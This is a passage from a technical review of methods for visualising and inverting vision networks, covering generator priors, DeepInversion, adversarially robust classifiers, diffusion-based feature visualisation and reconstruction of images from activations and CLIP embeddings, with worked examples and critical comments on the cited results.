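Nguyen and colleagues also investigated why the images generated for classes such as "school bus" rarely showed the whole object. Only 2% of the school bus training photographs showed a bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", whose generated images tended to show a whole lamp. The researchers moved the standard views of buses into a separate class, added altered copies to enlarge it, and retrained the classifier. The images generated for the new class showed entire buses with wheels and windows, so the earlier fragments seem to reflect what the classifier had learned.

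These are good tests, but they only cover properties that the generator can produce. If a unit detects something the generator can't produce, the search returns the closest substitute, and viewers can't tell this from the picture. Faces may be an example, because the method produced poor images of human and animal faces even for hidden units that seemed to detect them.

Comparing networks by the quality of their images is also risky. With the same generator, images for GoogLeNet were worse than those for CaffeNet, and images for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still. The generator may work better for networks that resemble CaffeNet, or the gradient may weaken on its way through a deeper network, so a poor image for the ResNet is not evidence that it learned something less coherent.

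The method is more convincing when it suggests something that people can test another way. Nguyen and colleagues made videos to excite a network that classifies human activities, and noticed that the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's classification hardly changed, so it evidently relied little on the order of events.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

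The generator method tends to produce nearly the same picture every time. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of the flower against a green background, although the training photographs varied much more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as an approximate way of drawing random samples. Each step changes the code $h$ in three ways:

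$$h \leftarrow h + \epsilon_1\big(R(h) - h\big) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log P_c(G(h))}{\partial h} + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The first change moves the code towards more typical codes, the second raises the log-probability of class $c$, and the last adds random noise.

The function $R$ is a denoising autoencoder, which restores a code from a corrupted copy. Its corrections point towards more probable codes. Suppose a code is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the corruption has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1. The best guess at the original is $R(h) = 0.990h$, so the correction is $-0.0099h$. This nearly equals the gradient of the log-probability, $-h$, multiplied by $\sigma^2$, which is $-0.01h$. An autoencoder can therefore give the direction of greater probability without calculating the probability.

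Older methods fit the same formula if the search runs over pixels instead of codes. With $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ at zero, the formula reduces to plain gradient ascent, which leads to fooling images. Adding a simple pull towards the average image gives the L2 penalty. The formula also helps in choosing between logit and probability, because the log-probability is the correct term for sampling.

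Nguyen and colleagues got their best results by building $R$ from networks they already had. The generator turns the code into an image, and the first layers of AlexNet, a relative of CaffeNet, turn the image back into a code. They set $\epsilon_1$ to $10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2$ to 1 and $\epsilon_3$ to $10^{-17}$. With so little noise, this is closer to gradient ascent with a weak pull than to true random sampling. The pull made a search for "planetarium" move from one planetarium to another instead of staying on one picture. When they made the pull too strong, the pictures became generic.

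To measure quality, they gave the pictures to another classifier, Inception. It recognised the intended class in 59.6% of them, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. They also report the Inception Score,

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's prediction for one image and $p(y)$ is the average prediction over all the images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the set covers many classes. The generated pictures scored 60.6 and real photographs 210.4. Pictures of the same class were also more alike than photographs are.

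The greater variety is useful for studying hidden units. One unit in AlexNet was already known as a face detector. The new method produced human and dog faces for it, but also houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. A single best image would probably not have shown that the unit also responds to such houses.

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, to search for images that match a sentence. This worked for red cars and blue cars but did badly with "giraffe", which wasn't among the generator's training classes. The generator may not be the only cause, because the captioning network worked from AlexNet's probabilities for the ImageNet classes, which don't include giraffes either.

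### DeepInversion and batch normalisation

Training a generator requires a large collection of photographs. Yin and colleagues designed DeepInversion to work without any, using statistics that many classifiers already store. During training, a batch normalisation layer calculates the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of images and uses them to rescale the channel's responses. It also keeps a running average of both, since the finished network may have to process one image at a time. These averages roughly summarise the training data at every level of the network.

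DeepInversion adds a penalty for departing from this summary. For a batch of synthetic images $\hat{x}$, let $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ be the channel means and variances in layer $l$, and let $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ be the stored averages. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_l \|\mu_l(\hat{x}) - \bar\mu_l\|_2 + \sum_l \|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \bar\sigma_l^2\|_2.$$

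The search starts from noise and minimises this penalty together with the classification error, total variation and the L2 norm.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 1 and a stored variance of 1. If static drives all the channel's responses up to 10, their mean is far too high. A batch in which every response is exactly 1 has the right mean but no variance. If half the responses are 0 and half are 2, both the mean and the variance match. The penalty therefore discourages extreme responses but leaves room for images to differ. But it treats each channel separately and ignores where in the image the responses occur, so a batch can match every stored statistic and still contain images with parts in the wrong places.

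Yin and colleagues tested the synthetic images by using them for distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). They trained the student only on these images, then measured its accuracy on real photographs. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Images for the student | VGG-11 teaching VGG-11 | ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18 |
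|---|---|---|
| Classification error only | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| With total variation and L2 penalties | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| DeepInversion | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| *Accuracy of the teacher* | 92.34% | 95.42% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so images made without any constraint taught the student almost nothing. The adaptive version adds a reward for images on which student and teacher disagree, which makes the examples harder and more varied.

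On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used DeepInversion to make 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 77.26%. A new ResNet-50 trained only on these images reached 73.8%, but this took 250 passes through them and an extra training technique. After 90 passes, it reached 68.0%. Real photographs gave better results with the same amount of training, even when they came from a different dataset. Training on 127,000 of those gave 72.3%, and training on 215,000 photographs from ImageNet gave 76.1%.

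Other classifiers mostly recognised the intended class, so the images evidently contain more than a pattern that activates one particular network. A ResNet-18 gave the intended label to 94.4% of the images made from a ResNet-50, and a VGG-11 did so for 80.1%. For images made with only the two simple penalties, the figures were 28.0% and 6.7%.

DeepInversion needs the stored values $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$, which a network without batch normalisation doesn't have. It therefore doesn't apply to every trained convolutional classifier, although Yin and colleagues say it does. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation instead, which recalculates its statistics for every input and doesn't store them. One could measure the missing averages on real photographs, but then the method would need data.

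DeepInversion only partly avoids the problem of outside knowledge, even though its statistics come from the classifier itself. The stored averages describe the whole training set, and the finished network uses them to rescale responses, not to judge whether an image looks real. Clouds may therefore appear around a balloon because they raise the "balloon" score or because they bring some channel closer to its stored average. Yin and colleagues also noticed that many backgrounds looked alike, with plain green for grass and blue for the sea. They suggest that the classifier had kept only what it needed to recognise objects, but also that the backgrounds could look alike because every search started from the same kind of noise.

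### Adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) object to image priors in general, because when a constraint makes pictures look better, it is hard to separate what came from the model from what came from the constraint. They instead change how the classifier learns, then run the search with no prior.

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error small. Adversarial training makes the error small even after the worst possible small change $\delta$ to each image:

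$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For each batch, the inner part holds the weights fixed and changes the images by gradient ascent to increase the error. The outer part then updates the weights on the changed images. Engstrom and colleagues used seven inner steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, shifts each colour value of each pixel by about two brightness levels out of 255.

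An example with invented numbers shows why this affects the gradients. Suppose a faint pixel pattern has a strength of +0.1 in every photograph of a dog and −0.1 in every photograph of a cat. A broad shape has a strength of +5 in dogs and −5 in cats, but the signs are reversed in 5% of photographs. A classifier that uses only the faint pattern is always right, while one that uses only the shape is right 95% of the time. If an adversary can change either strength by up to 1, they can turn +0.1 into −0.9, so the first classifier is always wrong. They can only reduce +5 to +4, so the second is still right 95% of the time.

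With ordinary training, the classifier would rely mostly on the faint pattern, so its gradient with respect to the image would look like static. Adversarial training would make it rely mostly on the shape instead, and the gradient would look like that shape. The example also shows why robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

Researchers haven't agreed on the full explanation. Engstrom and colleagues think that a network forced to ignore changes people don't notice will rely on features more like the ones people use. *MAGIC* (2022), which uses a robust classifier to synthesise images, describes two other views. One is that adversarial training makes the classifier invertible by teaching it more high-level features, and the other is that the training keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images.

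Engstrom and colleagues used plain gradient ascent to maximise single units in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. With the standard network, the result often looked like the starting image or an abstract pattern. With the robust network, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable feature from different starting points, including noise, and real photographs that strongly activated the unit also contained that feature. By stopping the search early, they could add stripes to an animal without otherwise changing the photograph much.

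### Synthesis scores for robust classifiers

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same idea to generate pictures. For a class $y$, they calculate the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixels in its training photographs, and draw a blurry random starting image from the normal distribution with those values. They then reduce the classification error without moving too far from the start:

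$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y).$$

On ImageNet, the pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, but their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attribute the high Inception Score to the pictures being essentially adversarial examples. Such examples often work on other networks too, so the pictures make the Inception classifier unusually confident, which raises the score. FID compares the pictures with real ones, so it is the better guide here, and BigGAN's pictures were closer to photographs. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN had the higher Inception Score, 9.22 to 7.5.

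Inception Scores are also hard to compare across papers. DeepInversion's images scored 60.6, the same as those from Plug and Play Generative Networks, but the match may mean little because even real ImageNet photographs score differently from paper to paper. Nguyen and colleagues report 210.4 for them, while Santurkar and colleagues, who used the training photographs rather than the validation set, report 331.9.

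The starting images complicate the claim that one classifier is enough, because they contain a class's typical colours and layout, taken directly from photographs. Engstrom and colleagues' searches start from noise, so they give clearer evidence of what a robust network has learned.

Robust training also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues if they are large enough. Santurkar and colleagues warn that a classifier for an easy task may use the background rather than the object, and they saw this in some robust classifiers for horses and zebras.

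The main difficulty with using a robust classifier to study a network already in use is that the two are different networks. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 57.9% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the standard one, and the model Santurkar and colleagues used for their pictures reached only 45%. Adversarial training removes the model's reliance on faint patterns, so if the deployed network depends on such patterns, pictures from its robust counterpart will leave them out. *MAGIC* compromises by using a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, which keeps a high accuracy and still has fairly structured gradients. The problem doesn't arise if the deployed network is itself robust, as some adversarially tuned CLIP models are.

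### Diffusion models as the prior

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to steer this process, adding its gradient at each step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a robust classifier steers better than a standard one. Here the classifier was used to make better pictures, but the same method can also help to explain a network.

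*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, and searches for a prompt instead of an image. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier under study scores the picture. The gradient runs back through all three networks to a set of vectors that influence BERT's choice of words. Because this gradient is weak, a second objective makes BERT more likely to repeat words that have worked well so far. The prompt has the advantage of being readable. For "dog sled", the five features that mattered most to one robust classifier were all incidental and did not include the sled.

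Stable Diffusion contains a lot of information about what things look like, so a control is essential. Carnemolla and colleagues made 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many activated the intended class. The average was 75 with their optimised prompts and 65 when the prompt was just the class name, which contains no information from the classifier. A realistic picture with a high score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the improvement over the plain name is more informative.

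The average rose from 43 to 63 for the 15 classes that depend on incidental features, but barely improved (86 to 88) for the 15 that depend on features of the object itself. One would hope to see the larger gain in the first group, but the results varied so much between classes that 15 is a small sample.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested whether bias from BERT or Stable Diffusion affects the results, by starting the search for one class with a misleading word, such as "lion" for "tiger". The search still found features of the right class. It can therefore recover from a misleading start, but Stable Diffusion may add something of its own to the finished picture.

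Prompts have another limitation, which is that some features are hard to put into words. EnergyDPS, the method in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore does without them. At each step of the diffusion process, it estimates what the finished image will look like, measures the activation $s$ of the chosen feature on that estimate, and nudges the image to increase it. The aim is to sample from

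$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the nudge. Suppose 1% of images contain a feature, with an activation of 1, and all the others have an activation of 0. At $\beta = 5$, each image with the feature becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times more likely relative to the rest, and 60% of the samples contain it.

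Sampling also avoids a problem with searching for the single best image, which is that this image may be quite unlike a typical one. If 150,528 pixel values each independently followed a standard normal distribution, the most probable image would be all zeros, a uniform grey. But almost every sample would look like noise and lie at a distance of about 388 from the grey image.

The researchers tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model that isn't a classifier because it was trained without labels. They used 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder and tuned each method to reach similar activations. Human raters then scored how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, an earlier method based on prompts. Only four people rated the images, though two AI models also ranked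 EnergyDPS first.

### Whose knowledge the image shows

Clearer images don't necessarily show more accurately what a feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds only to birds, and 60% of the diffusion model's bird pictures include a branch. The factor $e^{\beta s(x)}$ is the same with or without the branch, so about 60% of the bird samples will include one. We then can't tell from the samples whether the bird or the branch excites the feature, which is also a problem with collections of real photographs. A search over pixels has many faults, but it favours adding a branch only if the branch raises the response.

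A learned prior, like MACO's fixed spectrum, can hide some of what a model responds to. The EnergyDPS paper acknowledges that its prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but never occurs in photographs. This limitation is acceptable when studying what people would recognise in a feature, but not when studying why a network fails.

In one experiment, they steered the diffusion model with a DINOv3 feature and with CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched a fixed prompt, gradually increasing the prompt's influence. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match with the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content of the pictures changed markedly. Very different pictures can thus excite a feature nearly equally, and which of them we see depends on something other than the feature.

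## Reconstructing a photograph from a network's internal representation

Representation inversion tries to rebuild a photograph from a network's activations at one layer (the code), to find out what information the layer preserves. The upper layers are bound to discard much of the information in the image. AlexNet's input has 154,587 numbers (227 × 227 pixels in three colours), and its last layer has 1,000 outputs. If the network were linear, one could change an image in at least 153,587 independent directions without affecting the outputs. AlexNet isn't linear, but the count suggests that many images may share one code. To pick one of them, a method needs some assumption about which images are likely, and the methods differ mainly in where that assumption comes from.

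### Matching the activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and use gradient descent to bring the image's code closer to the photograph's code $\Phi_0$. They minimise

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x) - \Phi_0\|_2^2}{\|\Phi_0\|_2^2} + \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_6^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\big(h_{ij}^2 + v_{ij}^2\big).$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the codes. At every layer, it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose code is all zeros. The constant $\sigma$ is the average norm of natural images, so that $x$ can have a norm of about 1.

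The second term keeps pixel values within a normal range. Because of the sixth power, doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term hardly affects moderate values but strongly discourages extreme ones. The third term is the squared form of total variation, with the differences $h$ and $v$ defined as before. The square-root form produced isolated spikes here, because pooling makes the network sample some positions more than others and the square-root form only lightly penalises a large change confined to a tiny spot. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but also blurred the edges.

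Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet validation photographs from every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, with more smoothing for deeper layers. The errors below are distances between the code of a photograph and the code of its reconstruction, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs.

| Layer | Error | Typical reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
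| First convolutional | 10.0% | Almost the original photograph |
| Third convolutional | 14.4% | Photographic, but fuzzier |
| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | Fuzzier still |
| First fully connected | 18.6% | Parts like those in the original, but not identical |
| Last (1,000 outputs) | 8.5% | Some of these parts still identifiable |

The last layer has the lowest error but one of the least faithful pictures. This can happen because the error compares codes rather than pictures, and a code of 1,000 numbers is easy to match. The error also depends on the smoothing. For the fifth convolutional layer, it falls from 25.7% to 12.6% with the weakest setting, so the higher figure is a poor measure of how much information that layer has lost.

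### Several images for one code

Repeating the search gives different reconstructions from the same code. For a photograph of a flamingo, codes from the last layers produced pictures of several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. These pictures have nearly the same code as the original, which makes sense for a network trained only to name the object.

But these are only the images that the penalties allow. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothing much weaker, the codes matched even better (with an error of 5.3% for the last layer), but the images hardly resembled photographs.

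Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, reconstructed images without penalties and tested them on people. Participants sorted each image into one of 16 categories. They did little better than chance on images matched to the latest stages of standard networks, although the networks still classified these images like the originals. Images from self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, were no easier to recognise. Other networks mostly failed to recognise the images too, so much of what a late layer ignores seems to be specific to that network. A smoothness penalty made AlexNet's images easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more.

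Many of the images that a late layer represents in the same way look like noise. A prior selects a few that look like photographs, and it's easy to mistake these for the whole set.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, the decoder, to turn codes back into photographs. The decoder $f$ learns from many pairs of an image $x$ and its code $\phi$ by minimising

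$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - f(\phi)\|^2.$$

Training the decoder involves comparing the pixels of the reconstruction with those of the original photograph, whereas the search compares the two images' codes. The decoder also needs no hand-designed penalty, because it learns from its training photographs what images usually look like.

The best possible decoder returns the average of all the images that could have produced the code. To see why, let $m$ be that average for some code $\phi_0$. For any other answer $c$, the expected error is

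$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - c\|^2 \mid \phi_0\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|x - m\|^2 \mid \phi_0\big] + \|m - c\|^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = m$.

Suppose two equally common photographs have the same code, one with a white ball on the left of a black background and one with the ball on the right. If the decoder draws a single white ball, each pixel in the two possible places is wrong by 1 half the time, an average squared error of 0.5. If it draws two grey balls, each of those pixels is always wrong by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. A decoder trained to minimise squared error therefore draws two grey balls, which looks like neither photograph. A search for an image with a matching code would produce one sharp ball, but nothing in the image would show that the ball's position was a guess.

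Blur shows where the code leaves something undetermined, but it also makes the pictures poor. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox attribute their over-smoothed results to averaging over possible images. To fix this, they also trained the decoder to fool a discriminator, which makes it fill in details that the code doesn't determine. Nguyen and colleagues later used this kind of generator to search for preferred inputs. *FeatInv* (2025) instead trains a diffusion model to learn a distribution over images for each code, so that uncertainty can appear as differences between sharp pictures.

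### Colour and position in the top layers

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct the original photograph. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but even from the 1,000 final outputs, the decoder recovered the colours and the rough position of large objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers are sharper, but they completely lost the colours and positions.

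The code must have contained the information, but the search probably missed it because it affects the code so little. If moving an object changes the code by 1% of its length, the mismatch term changes by only 0.0001, which the smoothing term can easily outweigh. A decoder makes a large pixel error when it puts the object in the wrong place, so it learns to use that 1% change.

In another test, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue. The decoder recovered the colour precisely from the network's final outputs. It could still do so without the five largest outputs, but not from those five alone. Most of the information about the picture is therefore in the low scores for the remaining classes. In the first fully connected layer, the information is mostly in which units are active, since setting all the active units to the same value hardly changed the reconstructed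 pictures.

They also estimated how much information AlexNet loses because it was trained to classify images. They retrained its layers together with the decoder, purely for reconstruction, and kept the architecture and the size of the code the same. Reconstructions from the higher layers improved greatly, and those from the fifth convolutional layer were almost perfect. The original AlexNet therefore had room for this extra information but didn't keep it in a form the decoder could use.

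### A diffusion model as the prior

In *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) study inversion as a privacy risk. A phone may run the first layers of a network and send the activations to a server, where someone could try to recover the photograph from them. Researchers can also use the method to study what information a layer keeps.

They search the input $v$ of a latent diffusion model $D$, similar to Stable Diffusion, for a picture whose activations match the target $z$:

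$$\min_v\; \|F(D(\bar v)) - z\|^2 + \lambda\, TV(D(\bar v)), \qquad \bar v = \frac{v - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)}.$$

$F$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer. Rescaling $v$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 keeps it close to the random noise that the diffusion model is designed to take as input. Each run takes 1,500 search steps, and the diffusion model makes each picture in 20 denoising steps.

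One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared error}}.$$

A typical error of 8 brightness levels gives about 30 decibels, and an error of 57 levels gives about 13. Zhang and colleagues print the formula without the squares, probably by mistake, so it is safest to compare their figures only with each other. These are the averages for 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50:

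| What the search changes | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pixels | 28.9 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| The input of the diffusion model's image decoder | 35.4 | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| The input of the whole diffusion model | 40.2 | 37.0 | 29.9 |

The activations are the same in each column, so the improvement comes from the prior. A higher PSNR means that the reconstruction is closer to the actual photograph, not just that it looks better. The activations at layer 36 evidently still narrow down the photograph a great deal, but a search over pixels can't make use of this.

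### Whether CLIP keeps more of the image

Zhang and colleagues also inverted the output of a CLIP image encoder, and reported that CLIP is much easier to invert than a classification network at the same depth. They don't give a table of matched layers, but their other results allow a rough comparison. SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, is 1 for identical images.

| Source of the activations | PSNR | SSIM |
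|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, output | 13.2 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, layer 48 | 5.2 | 0.03 |
| ViT-base classifier, layer 8 | 4.3 | 0.02 |

The photographs for the two classifiers, unlike those for CLIP, had plain backgrounds such as sky or snow. That should, if anything, have made them easier to reconstruct, so CLIP's advantage is probably real.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP retains more of the image because it has to support many tasks, while a classifier can drop whatever doesn't help it name the object. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from several hundred times as many images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It is also unclear whether "output features" means CLIP's final embedding, which has 512 numbers, or the vectors for all 50 tokens, which have 38,400 in total and would be far easier to invert.

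Other studies give the explanation mixed support. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of the same design for a range of encoders, using 115,000 photographs. They compared SigLIP, which like CLIP learns only by matching images with text, with SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions and fill in hidden parts of images. SigLIP2 gave clearly better reconstructions at all four resolutions tested, so matching images with captions is not an especially good way to make an encoder keep detail. But they scored the reconstructions by their similarity to the originals according to CLIP and SigLIP2, so details that both encoders ignore didn't affect the scores. They also didn't test an ImageNet classifier, so CLIP could still keep more detail than a classifier, even if it keeps less than SigLIP2.

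In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the activations for 64 photographs and tested how much they could add before the search failed to recover the photographs. The classifier VGG19 and the self-supervised DINOv2 tolerated heavy noise in their lower and middle layers, while CLIP did so mainly in its lower layers. This seems to favour the classifier over CLIP, though noise tolerance doesn't measure how much detail a layer keeps. Layers with more activations tended to tolerate more noise, which may explain part of VGG19's advantage.

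*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) has the better-controlled design, with CLIP and the self-supervised method DINO trained on the same 10 million images with the same architecture. CLIP gave very similar embeddings to some pairs of images that DINO separated, apparently because its embeddings mainly reflected the kind of object and any text in the picture. But very similar embeddings can still differ enough for a decoder to tell them apart. Repeating the experiment with a classifier in place of DINO, and training a decoder for each network, would test Zhang and colleagues' explanation directly. CLIP's output seems easier to invert, but the reason is uncertain.

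### Information present and information used

A good reconstruction shows that the code contains the information, provided that the prior didn't supply it. Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG and SIFT, two older descriptions of images, which they computed from greyscale pictures. The decoder still coloured the grass, trees and sky, usually correctly, because it had learned their usual colours. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their diffusion model a short description of the background, such as "snow". PSNR for layer 48 of ResNet-50 rose from 5.2 to 14.9, although the activations contained no more information than before.

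To check whether a decoder is relying on its prior, one can use a detail that the prior makes unlikely, such as a blue apple. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a single rotation of SigLIP2's token vectors that swaps red and blue in the reconstruction. They had not trained their decoder on colour-swapped photographs, so the colours must have come from the code.

A poor reconstruction is weaker evidence about what a representation contains than a good one, because the decoder may be at fault. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) gave three decoders the same activations from one layer of DINOv3. Their peak signal-to-noise ratios were 14.3, 17.5 and 25.1 dB, or typical errors of about 49, 34 and 14 brightness levels out of 255. The two weaker decoders had been trained on fixed combinations of layers and worked poorly with a single one. Someone who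 had tested only the first decoder might have concluded that the layer had lost most of the detail.

A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the network uses the recovered information. AlexNet computes its 1,000 logits as weighted sums of the 4,096 activations in the previous layer, so at least 3,096 independent directions in that layer have no effect on any logit. A decoder can read the brightness of the background from one of these directions even though the classifier doesn't use it.

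Detail that helps to rebuild an image may also do little for recognition. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for three encoders and measured the FID between the reconstructions and the original photographs. They also reported how well a linear classifier recognised ImageNet classes from each encoder's features.

| Encoder | FID of reconstructions | Classification accuracy |
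|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |

MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the best reconstructions and the lowest accuracy. FID compares whole sets of images, so a decoder can add plausible texture that wasn't in the original without worsening its score. However, the difference in accuracy is large.

Onoo and colleagues propose that a code represents whatever one can recover from it. By that definition, AlexNet's last hidden layer could represent the brightness of a background that has no influence on the network's answer. The definition suits someone worried about privacy, but explaining a prediction requires changing the information and seeing whether the prediction changes. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this when they recoloured the apple, and concluded from AlexNet's predictions that colour can matter a great deal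 for classification.

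## Inverting CLIP from a sentence

CLIP can be inverted from a sentence instead of a photograph. The text encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, and gradient ascent changes a picture until the image encoder gives it a similar embedding. As with an ordinary classifier, optimising raw pixels tends to produce static, so the methods differ mainly in how they constrain the picture.

### The objective

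For a prompt $p$, an image encoder $V$ and a text encoder $T$, the search solves

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[\cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big)\big] - \text{Reg}(x).$$

Here $A$ is a random change to the picture, such as a shift or a different tint, and $\text{Reg}$ is a penalty such as total variation. Each step approximates the average over $A$ with a batch of altered copies.

With $e$ for the picture's embedding and $t$ for the prompt's, the gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to $e$ is

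$$\frac{\partial \cos(e,t)}{\partial e} = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\left(\frac{t}{\|t\|} - \cos(e,t)\,\frac{e}{\|e\|}\right).$$

This vector is at right angles to $e$, so each step turns the embedding towards the prompt. Making the embedding longer does not help the search, whereas making all of a layer's responses larger can often raise a logit. CLIP's training compared every image with thousands of wrong captions, but this search uses only the prompt, so a picture can move closer to the prompt and to many unrelated sentences at once.

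The range of similarities is also narrow. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, scored pictures from Imagic, an image-editing method, against the texts they were supposed to match. The average similarity was 0.303, while plain noise scored 0.203. Ganz and Elad then altered the noise to raise its score, changing it by at most two brightness levels out of 255. People would hardly notice this change, but it raised the score to 0.304, about the same as the Imagic pictures.

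### Generators, brush strokes and trained decoders

Several early methods avoided noise by optimising something other than pixels. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) describes VQGAN-CLIP, which searches the latent code of a pretrained image generator, and CLIPDraw, which adjusts the Bézier curves that make up a drawing. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) mentions a third, Deep Daze, which adjusts the weights of a small network that computes the picture. All three use gradients from a frozen CLIP. DALL-E 2 instead trains one diffusion model to turn the text embedding into an image embedding and another to turn that into pixels. Like any learned prior, these models make the resulting pictures weaker evidence about CLIP.

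Limiting the search to strokes doesn't by itself keep out adversarial patterns. Ganz and Elad ran CLIPDraw on 100 prompts, with and without random changes to the drawing at each step. They then used two other CLIP models to match each drawing to one of the 100 prompts. Without the random changes, the models matched 1% and 2% of the drawings correctly, about as good as guessing. With the changes, they matched 70% and 31% correctly. The three methods below, which search for the picture directly using an ordinary CLIP model, also rely on such changes.

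### Three resolutions in turn

Kazemi and colleagues start from random noise and optimise the pixels with Adam for 3,400 steps, at a learning rate of 0.1. The picture is 64 pixels wide for the first 900 steps, 128 for the next 900, and 224 for the remaining 1,600. At 64 × 64 pixels it has 12,288 colour values, about a twelfth of the final number. Its finest possible stripes repeat every 2 pixels, equivalent to every 7 pixels at full size, so the main shapes have to form before finer static can appear.

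At every step, each copy in the batch gets its own random changes:

- a rotation of up to 30 degrees, a shift of up to 10% of the width and height, and a change of scale to between 0.7 and 1.2 times the original size
- changes of up to 40% in brightness, contrast and saturation, and a small change of hue
- Gaussian noise, with a probability of one half.

The reasoning is that if a picture matches a prompt, a tilted or slightly recoloured copy should match it too.

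The penalty is

$$\text{Reg}(x) = \alpha\,TV(x) + \beta\,\|x\|_1,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute pixel values. The L2 penalty pulls hardest on the largest values. The L1 penalty pulls on all of them equally, so it can reduce weak ones all the way to zero.

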